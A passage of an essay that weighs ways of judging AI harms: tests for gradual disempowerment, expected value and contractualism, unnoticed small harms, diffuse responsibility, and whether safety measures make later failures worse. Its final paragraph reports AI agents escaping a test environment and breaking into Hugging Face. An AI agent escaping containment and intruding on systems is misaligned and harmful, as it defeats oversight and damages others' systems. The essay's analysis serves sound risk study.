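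Representation alone would not restore people's leverage, though. Striking workers have leverage because their employer needs the labor they withhold. A government that needs nothing from a person can ignore that person's delegate, however well the delegate argues. Delegates would therefore help most in a country where courts and elections still bind the government.

### Testing a claim that predicts no incidents

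The most serious methodological objection to *Gradual Disempowerment* is that its thesis is hard to refute. The paper says that prosperity could mask the loss of influence, so bad outcomes seem to support the thesis but good outcomes don't count against it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that people might not detect the decline until they had given up authority, and calls for a formal definition and studies that track changes over time.

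A useful indicator is one that would probably look different if Kulveit and colleagues were wrong. Suppose someone thinks the thesis has a 10% chance of being true. A further fall in labour's share of income might be 90% likely if the thesis is true and 70% likely if it is false, since the share has been falling for decades. Seeing the fall should raise the probability only to 12.5%. Now suppose researchers look instead for cuts in public services in places where AI has replaced most workers, and such cuts are 60% likely if the thesis is true and 15% likely if it is false. Finding them should raise the probability from 10% to 31%, and not finding them should lower it to 5%.

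Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, how many major company decisions AI makes, and how complex laws become. Legal complexity is a poor indicator because it can increase for many other reasons. The table lists some more precise tests.

| What to measure | Evidence for the thesis | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| People's total income, including benefits and dividends | Most people's share falls in many countries | Benefits and widely held shares make up for lost wages |
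| Public services and rights where AI does most of the work | Governments cut them once they need fewer workers | They hold up as well as elsewhere |
| How often officials catch errors that testers plant in AI advice | Officials catch fewer each year | Officials keep catching them |
| Drills in which an organisation runs without AI | Staff can no longer do the work at any reasonable cost | Staff can take over again |

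The drills would be especially informative because the thesis requires the loss of control to be permanent. An organisation that relies heavily on AI but can still work without it has not lost control in that sense. Drills would also address Kasirzadeh's concern, since an organisation that can run without AI can better withstand a failure. A hospital or a tax office could start drills now, while it still employs people who remember how to do the work without AI.

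## Philosophical arguments about adding up harm

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether many small losses can outweigh one death, and whether it is wrong to add an imperceptible amount to a large harm. Most of these arguments were not about AI, but their conclusions support different ways of judging an AI system.

### Expected value and unseen victims

The argument for comparing outcomes has three premises: a harm is equally bad whoever suffers it, harms to different people add up, and people who are unsure of the results should choose the option with the lowest expected harm. If all three are true, a regulator should approve whichever system has the lowest expected total harm, whether or not anyone can identify its victims.

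The usual defence of maximising expected value is that it gives the best total result over many choices. Suppose a health service must choose 1,000 times between saving one life for certain and taking a 10% chance of saving 20. Always taking the certain option saves 1,000 people, while always gambling saves about 2,000, with a standard deviation of about 190. This defence is weaker for a one-off choice, because a single gamble has a 90% chance of saving nobody.

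The economist John Harsanyi gave a defence in 1955 that doesn't depend on repetition. He proved that if individuals and society both follow the standard axioms of rational choice under risk, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society must be maximising a weighted sum of individual welfare. Critics deny that society has to follow those axioms. For example, if two equally sick patients need the same kidney, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to one of them outright, even though the expected total is the same.

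Expected value calculations also give weight to rare disasters, which incident counts may not. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. A passenger with 40 years left to live would lose 146 days of life on average, although 99 times out of 100 there would be no crash to report.

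Advocates of outcome comparison object that judging by incidents makes vivid cases count for more than many deaths that go unnoticed. A robotaxi's victim is a known person with a family, but nobody can identify the people who die because a city bans a safer car. Philosophers call the known person an identified victim and the others statistical victims.

The Petrie-Flom Center's *Identified Versus Statistical Lives* (2015) describes a general tendency to help identified people first, which leads societies to favour treatment over prevention. In *Sympathy and callousness* (2007), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic reported that teaching donors about this bias made them give less to identified victims and no more to statistical ones. However, according to the *Sympathy and callousness* entry in FORRT's database of repeated studies, Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2024 and found no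 identified-victim effect, so the psychological evidence for the tendency is weaker than it once seemed.

The complaint about incidents can still hold despite this result, because it concerns institutions as well as donors. Lawsuits, recalls and news stories usually start with particular people, so they can favour identified victims even if the public has no such bias. A defender of incident-based evaluation can answer that studying one victim's case often reveals a cause that would otherwise hurt others. That is a good reason to investigate every death, but it doesn't justify banning a system that causes fewer deaths than the alternative.

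### Should harms to different people be added up?

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon denies that harms to different people simply add up. According to his contractualism, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. People may object only on their own behalf, so a million people with small complaints cannot combine them into a large one. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) illustrates this with a choice between saving Ann from a fatal illness and sparing any number of people a mild headache. Someone who adds up harms must let Ann die if enough people would otherwise have headaches. A contractualist saves her, because nobody with a headache has a complaint as strong as hers.

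Most people would side with the contractualist here, but refusing to add up harms gives implausible results when the harms are similar in size. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example based on the work of Derek Parfit, in which either one person suffers agony for 100 years or a million people each suffer it for 100 years minus a day. The single person has the strongest complaint, so strict contractualism requires sparing that person and letting the million suffer.

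Contractualists can reply that the complaints are close enough to count as equal, and that the number of people on each side may then break the tie. Some philosophers go further and allow harms to be added up, but only when they are comparably serious, which seems a reasonable compromise. For chatbots, it would mean that no amount of mild relief from boredom could justify a teenager's death, but relieving many people's severe depression might justify a small risk of one.

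### Judging a risk before or after the result

AI developers seldom know in advance whom their systems will hurt, so contractualists need an account of risk. In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) argues for judging complaints beforehand, or *ex ante*, by discounting each person's possible harm by its probability. Scanlon originally judged complaints by the result, or *ex post*, so if someone will foreseeably die, that person's complaint counts in full even though nobody yet knows who it will be.

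Frick's main example is a virus that will kill a million children unless they all get one of three vaccines. Rüger assigns a healthy life a value of 10, a life with one paralysed leg 8, and death 0. Compared with full health, a paralysed leg is therefore a loss of 2 and death a loss of 10.

| Vaccine | Total expected loss | Largest individual loss, judged beforehand | Largest individual loss, judged by the result |
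|---|---|---|---|
| A: every child survives with one paralysed leg | 2,000,000 | 2 | 2 |
| B: each child has a 0.1% chance of dying | 10,000 | 0.01 | 10 |
| C: 1,000 known children die | 10,000 | 10 | 10 |

Someone who minimises expected loss is indifferent between B and C and rejects A. Someone who judges by the result chooses A, because it is the only vaccine that kills nobody. Frick prefers B to A and A to C. He reasons that a guardian who cared about only one child would choose B over A, and so would every other child's guardian (an expected value of 9.99 against 8). Afterwards, one could tell each family that the decision was the best available for their own child.

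Judging by the result seems far too strict. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a careful driver kills Bob, who is walking his dog. Bob's death outweighs any other person's inconvenience at having no car, so this version of contractualism seems to forbid driving. Judging beforehand avoids this conclusion, but *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) points out that this makes it unclear how contractualism differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

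Rüger raises a similar objection with an example. A villain has locked 26 hostages in separate boxes and offers a choice. Either he shoots at the one hostage whose box will not stop a bullet, or he shoots at the other 25, whose stronger boxes will save their lives but leave them slightly disfigured, with a wellbeing of 9.5 out of 10. If everyone knows that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists save her. If nobody knows who is in it, each hostage has an expected wellbeing of 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Frick's view then requires letting one hostage die to spare the other 25 a minor injury.

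The answer still depends on how many people are in strong boxes. Shooting the weak box is better for each hostage only when more than 20 others would otherwise be disfigured (0.5 × 20 = 10). Rüger thinks a contractualist should find this hard to accept, since adding a twenty-first person doesn't make anyone's injury worse.

This matters for AI because companies can affect how much they know about their users. If nobody knows which users a chatbot endangers, each user may have a small risk and a larger expected benefit. Once the company identifies the vulnerable users, those users have a strong complaint. It would be perverse if a company could make its product acceptable by choosing not to find out. Frick can partly answer this, because he excuses ignorance only when learning more would be unreasonably burdensome. A company whose software already flags messages about self-harm could not be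 excused on that ground.

Steuwer's *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* instead proposes discounting complaints by objective risk rather than by what the decision-maker knows. If a child's genes ensure that a vaccine won't work, losing the genetic test results should not weaken the child's complaint. It is difficult to decide what counts as objective risk, since almost any accident might look inevitable with enough information.

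Robotaxis do well on all these views if Waymo's injury figures for surface streets are right. Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists all face less risk beforehand. If harm is judged by the result instead, someone may die whether people or software drive, so the strongest complaints on each side are equal and the number of people harmed can decide between them. Contractualism is a more serious obstacle for a product that gives many people a small benefit but kills a few who would otherwise have lived.

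Contractualists also disagree about identified victims. In one of Frick's examples, a mine's owners can rescue Jones, who is trapped, or spend the money on reducing 100 other miners' risk of death from 3% to 1%, which would save two lives on average. Frick would rescue Jones, because facing certain death gives him a stronger claim than any miner whose risk would fall by 2 percentage points. But if there were 1,000 other miners, the safety work would save 20 lives on average, and Frick concedes that here his theory goes too far. He would let other moral principles, such as concern for the total loss of life, override it. This is sensible, but it means that a regulator sometimes has to add up harms.

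Software makes it harder to separate rules from individual acts. The philosopher Frances Kamm asks whether ambulances may speed if this saves five patients for every pedestrian killed. Many people say yes, but most find a rule against braking for a pedestrian in plain view monstrous, even if stopping would mean that five patients die. A human driver decides whether to brake with the pedestrian in view, but the engineer who programs a driverless ambulance decides months earlier, when each pedestrian's death is only a statistical risk. Judging only at that earlier stage could therefore permit the rule against braking.

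### Risk to people who get no benefit

Frick's appeal to each person's own interest works best when everyone can gain. It is harder to apply to Jeb, an example in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025). Jeb is an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path, and he loses an arm to debris from an aircraft. Ten million people in his position each face a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of such an injury, so about ten will be injured.

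Before anyone is hurt, each person's risk is small enough that the benefits of air travel outweigh it. Endörfer objects that this reasoning supports compensating people only for the risk, whereas those who are hurt deserve compensation for their injuries. If a lost arm is worth $1 million, airlines could pay all ten million people $1 each, or pay the ten injured people $1 million each. Both plans cost $10 million, but Jeb would receive only $1 for the loss of his arm under the first plan.

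The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a reply in defense of air travel. Jeb gains nothing from aircraft, but he does benefit from a society that lets people live as they choose, including by farming without modern machines. This may justify permitting flights, but not leaving him uncompensated. The reply also does little to justify the harm to the Spanish schoolgirls whose classmates used an app to make fake nude images of them. They gained nothing from the app and have little reason to protect the freedom to make such images.

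### When past averages mislead

Outcome comparison also needs an average that is worth trusting. Losses are heavy-tailed when rare, enormous events contribute much of the expected total. Suppose that a type of AI system can cause three sizes of disaster:

| Deaths in one disaster | Chance each year | Expected deaths each year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 500 | 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 50 |
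| All | | 80 |

There is a 96% chance that neither of the larger disasters will happen in 20 years. If neither does, the recorded average will be about 10 deaths a year, an eighth of the true expected number. Even over a century, there is an 81% chance that neither will happen.

This is an objection to using past averages, and someone who believes in expected value can accept it and estimate the chance of disasters that have not happened yet. But the total then depends mostly on a guess. If the chance of the largest disaster is 1 in 200,000 instead of 1 in 20,000, the expected total falls from 80 deaths a year to 35, and if it is 1 in 2,000, the total rises to 530. Twenty years without such a disaster would be consistent with all three estimates.

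It may be easier to limit the largest possible loss than to estimate its probability. A company that updates a tenth of its self-driving fleet at a time doesn't need to know the exact chance of a bad update, because if one goes wrong, most vehicles will still be running the old version. Averages work better for ordinary car crashes, because a single crash can injure only a limited number of people. Waymo's record on city streets is therefore a better guide to future crash injuries than to the harm from a fleet-wide failure during an earthquake.

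### Harms too small to notice

Parfit gave the classic argument for looking beyond single acts in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in a chapter on "mistakes in moral mathematics". He imagines a thousand torturers, each of whom used to turn one victim's switch a thousand times. No single turn made a noticeable difference, but together they took the victim from mild pain to agony. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer exactly as before, yet each torturer can truthfully say that he made nobody's pain noticeably worse.

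The torturers are plainly doing something terrible, so it must be a mistake to judge each act only by its own noticeable effects. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. This supports judging gradual disempowerment by its system-wide effects, since no single decision to hand a task to AI takes away anyone's influence.

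Another mistake Parfit identifies is ignoring very small chances. He considers nuclear reactors with many components, each of which has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day. If there are 100 reactors with 100 such components each, there are 10,000 of these chances every day. An engineer who ignored each one because it was so small would overlook a 63% chance of catastrophe within 100 days.

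Shelly Kagan replied in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) that expected value already covers such cases. His simplest example is a butcher who orders 25 more chickens each time he has sold 25. A customer's purchase probably changes nothing, but it has a 1-in-25 chance of triggering an order for 25 birds, so its expected effect is one chicken. Kagan argues that the torturers are in the same position. If a victim goes from mild pain to agony, some press must change how the pain feels, and any torturer might be the one who makes it. On average, each torturer adds a thousandth of the agony for each of a thousand victims, which is as much as torturing one person fully.

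Julia Nefsky answered Kagan the same year. A victim can easily distinguish the first setting from the last, but may be unable to distinguish any setting from the next. If someone asked after every turn whether the pain was worse than at the start, the victim would eventually say yes, but that answer would not show that the latest setting felt any different from the one before. "Worse" may be vague in the way "heap" is, since no single grain turns a few grains of sand into a heap. In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), Nefsky argues that people can have reason to act because they could help bring about a result, even if no single contribution changes it.

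Kagan's reply is convincing for harms that come in countable units, such as lost jobs or injuries, because the total cannot change unless some step changes it, but less so for a gradual loss of trust or influence, which may have no exact threshold. Even with countable harms, the average can mislead someone who knows roughly where they are in the sequence. When ten employers adopt the same hiring software in turn, the first shuts out nobody new, while the tenth doubles the share of applicants rejected everywhere, from 25% to 50%. Early adopters can correctly calculate that they did almost no harm. Someone has to study the whole sequence to warn the later ones, so expected-value calculations depend on system-wide assessment for their numbers.

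### Cluelessness and where to stop counting

Systemic assessment is difficult because effects never stop spreading. James Lenman's *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, one of whose distant descendants is Hitler. Lenman argues that the foreseeable effects of an act are usually a tiny part of its total effects, so people who judge acts by all their consequences have almost no idea which acts are right.

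Hilary Greaves offered a partial answer in *Cluelessness* (2016). Often there is no reason to expect the unknown effects to be good rather than bad, so they cancel out in expectation and an evaluator can ignore them. For example, a robotaxi that arrives a minute early may change who meets whom, and so who is alive in 200 years, but so may one that arrives a minute late.

Greaves thinks the real difficulty arises when there are serious reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. An AI system that processes benefit claims faster will help people now, but over time it might also strengthen public trust in government, or leave officials unable to overrule the system. Suppose the immediate benefit is worth 1 unit and the remote effect is either 50 units of good or 50 of harm. If the two are equally likely, the system is worth adopting. If the chance of harm is 51%, the expected remote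 effect is −1, which cancels the benefit, but no evaluator can claim to know such a probability to within a percentage point.

Outcome comparison also has this problem, because leaving out remote effects amounts to assuming that they cancel out. The problem is worse for systemic assessment, which is mainly about those effects. One reasonable response is to prefer choices that people can reverse, since they may learn more later.

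Assessors also have no natural point at which to stop counting effects, and their verdict can change depending on where they stop. Rushed patches for flaws found by AI may look harmful once an assessor counts the outages they cause, and worthwhile again once the assessor counts the break-ins they prevent. An assessor could stop when the remaining effects are too small to change the decision, or when nobody has evidence about whether those effects are good or bad. The assessor should state this rule in advance, because otherwise they can easily stop wherever they get the answer they prefer.

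### What should count as "safety"?

The boundary problem also affects the word "safety". *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) argues that the word's meaning has widened in discussions of AI. The paper takes the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it for the gradual expansion of ideas such as bullying and trauma. In the 1970s, for example, researchers used "bullying" for repeated, intentional aggression by more powerful children. The term later came to include milder acts and the behaviour of adults at work.

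Fearnley and Habli compare current usage of "safety" with a common definition in safety engineering, freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. The term has since expanded to cover different kinds of problem, such as discrimination, damage to democracy and human extinction, as well as less severe harm, such as low mood or emotional dependence on a chatbot.

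They think a broader idea of safety encourages developers to look for more kinds of harm and to explain which ones they have addressed. But it has also caused disputes among researchers, and it can leave the term with little meaning. They quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who compares broadening the term to asking America's workplace safety agency to prevent discrimination and retrain people who lose their jobs. Another danger is "safetywashing", in which a company presents a general improvement in its model as progress on safety.

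In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue for defining AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. This includes work on bias, privacy and misinformation as well as catastrophes. They argue that narrower definitions draw arbitrary lines, and that people should judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits.

That is a good argument about what researchers should study, but a regulator deciding whether to approve a product needs a narrower test. If "unsafe" can mean anything from a fatal crash to a slightly worse mood, the public learns very little from hearing that a product is unsafe. Regulators can avoid much of the dispute by naming the harm. Someone can test the claim "this chatbot increases loneliness" without deciding whether loneliness counts as a safety problem. Some of the widening in what "unsafe" means also has nothing to do with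 AI. Fearnley and Habli acknowledge that safety engineers already use other definitions, and in Leveson's method, stakeholders can list any loss they want to avoid.

### Responsibility and the problem of many hands

An average can show that a system does harm without showing that anyone is to blame. Holding someone responsible normally requires an act or omission, a victim and a causal link between them. The person must also have been able to foresee the harm and act differently. Investigating incidents can establish all of this. Jeb's compensation also depends on an investigation, because someone has to find out that he lost an arm and that an aircraft caused it.

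In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described what happens when these links are missing. So many officials contribute to a government decision that it can be hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result. He called this the problem of many hands. The person at the top may have known or controlled too little to be a fair target for blame, and blaming the whole organisation can let every individual in it escape. Thompson thought officials should answer for their own contributions, even when many others contributed.

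AI increases the number of parties who can contribute to a harm. One company may train a model, another may build a product on it and a third may decide how to use it. If an assessor concludes only that "the system" caused the harm, each company can agree and change nothing. An investigation of one event can instead show who ignored a warning or switched off a brake.

Requiring an identifiable act, victim and cause rewards companies whose harms are hard to trace. Suppose one design does $1 million of damage to each of ten people, who all prove the cause and are fully compensated. Another does $100,000 of damage to each of 1,000 people, but only ten of them can prove the cause and win compensation. The second design does $100 million of damage, ten times as much as the first, but its maker pays $1 million in compensation instead of $10 million, so a company that cares only about minimizing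 compensation will choose the more harmful design.

Courts can miss statistical harm even when its size is known. If a product multiplies the risk of some injury by R, the chance that it caused a particular user's injury is roughly

1 − 1 ÷ R

A claimant in a civil case must usually show that the product more likely than not caused the injury. Without further evidence about the individual, that requires R to be above 2. If chatbots raised the number of suicides among their users by a tenth, R would be 1.1, and the chance that a chatbot caused any particular death would be about 9%. Among 81,000 deaths a year, about 7,400 would be due to chatbots, but no family could win on the statistics alone. Conversation logs might give some families a much stronger case, which is one reason to preserve them.

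The law can sometimes assign responsibility without tracing each injury to its source. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women claimed that a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy had given them cancer, but they could not tell which company had made the pills. California's Supreme Court allowed them to recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to each company's share of the market. A similar rule could apply if several companies' chatbots caused the same kind of harm. It would still require good evidence that the chatbots cause that harm, and such evidence usually has to come from comparing outcomes.

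### Does preventing small failures lead to larger ones?

All these arguments rely on the assumption that preventing a harmful failure is at least a good start. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) question this in *AI Safety*, presenting their argument as a puzzle about which assumption to give up. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall. Giving it to her would be wrong, because she would fall from a greater height.

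Their argument about AI has four premises:

- A serious failure will happen at some point.
- The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the result to be.
- Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure, because they delay it.
- People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people should not adopt such safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues exclude ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, which does not obviously make the instruments more dangerous later. They also suggest defining a failure as an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people. No incident in the robotaxi, chatbot or hiring software cases comes close to that, so the argument is not a reason to tolerate crashes or bad advice.

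One objection to the conclusion is that failure isn't certain. If the risk starts at 10% a year and never changes, failure is bound to happen eventually. But if the risk halves every year, the chance of ever failing is only about 19%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve so quickly, because it depends on fallible people and equipment and gets harder as it approaches perfection, while doing damage requires no precision. They may be right that the risk can never reach zero. But if it stopped falling at 0.1% a year, the chance of failure would take nearly 700 years to reach 50%, leaving a long time to find something better.

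People could also reduce the damage from a failure instead of preventing it, as a rope does when a climber falls. Cappelen and colleagues reply that such measures can also change when failures happen, which may increase the average damage if damage rises steeply with time. For example, if damage equals the square of the number of years before a failure, a failure certain to come in year 10 does 100 units of damage, while one equally likely to come in year 5 or year 15 does 125 on average. Cappelen and colleagues still accept that a measure that both prevents falls and limits the harm from them, such as handles fixed to the rock, could be a great idea. Limits on what an AI agent can access may work the same way, since they can stop some failures and contain others.

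The argument's most doubtful step is its focus on the first failure. Suppose a failure in year *t* kills 10,000 × *t* people, and AI keeps becoming more powerful whether or not it fails. Suppose also that safety measures cut the yearly chance of failure from 50% to 10%.

| | Without safety measures | With safety measures |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for the first failure | 2 years | 10 years |
| Expected deaths in the first failure | 20,000 | 100,000 |
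| Expected deaths from all failures over 20 years | 1,050,000 | 210,000 |

Safety measures make the first failure five times as deadly but cut total deaths by four-fifths. Cappelen and colleagues consider repeated failures and reply that if chalk is bad for one climb, it is bad for every climb. That may be true of a climber, who returns to the ground after each fall. But AI companies would keep their chips and knowledge after a disaster, so their next system could start out as capable as the one that failed.

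An early failure would therefore help only if it led people to stop or become much more careful. Cappelen and colleagues assume this could happen when they suggest that a small disaster might prompt better protection against a larger one. Yet they doubt that people can learn from failures fast enough to keep up with AI. If people learn little, the early disaster kills thousands for almost no benefit. But people who can learn a lot from a disaster may also be able to learn from near misses and tests, without anyone dying. The case for withholding safety measures holds only if people learn from a catastrophe but not from anything milder. That is possible, since governments sometimes act only after a disaster, but it is a much narrower claim than the argument's four premises suggest.

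Learning from milder failures has had mixed results. The Hugging Face break-in led other developers to find similar incidents of their own, but Waymo's first repair failed to keep its cars out of closed freeway lanes. Testing is also a safe way to learn only if the system being tested can't get out, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from a test environment.
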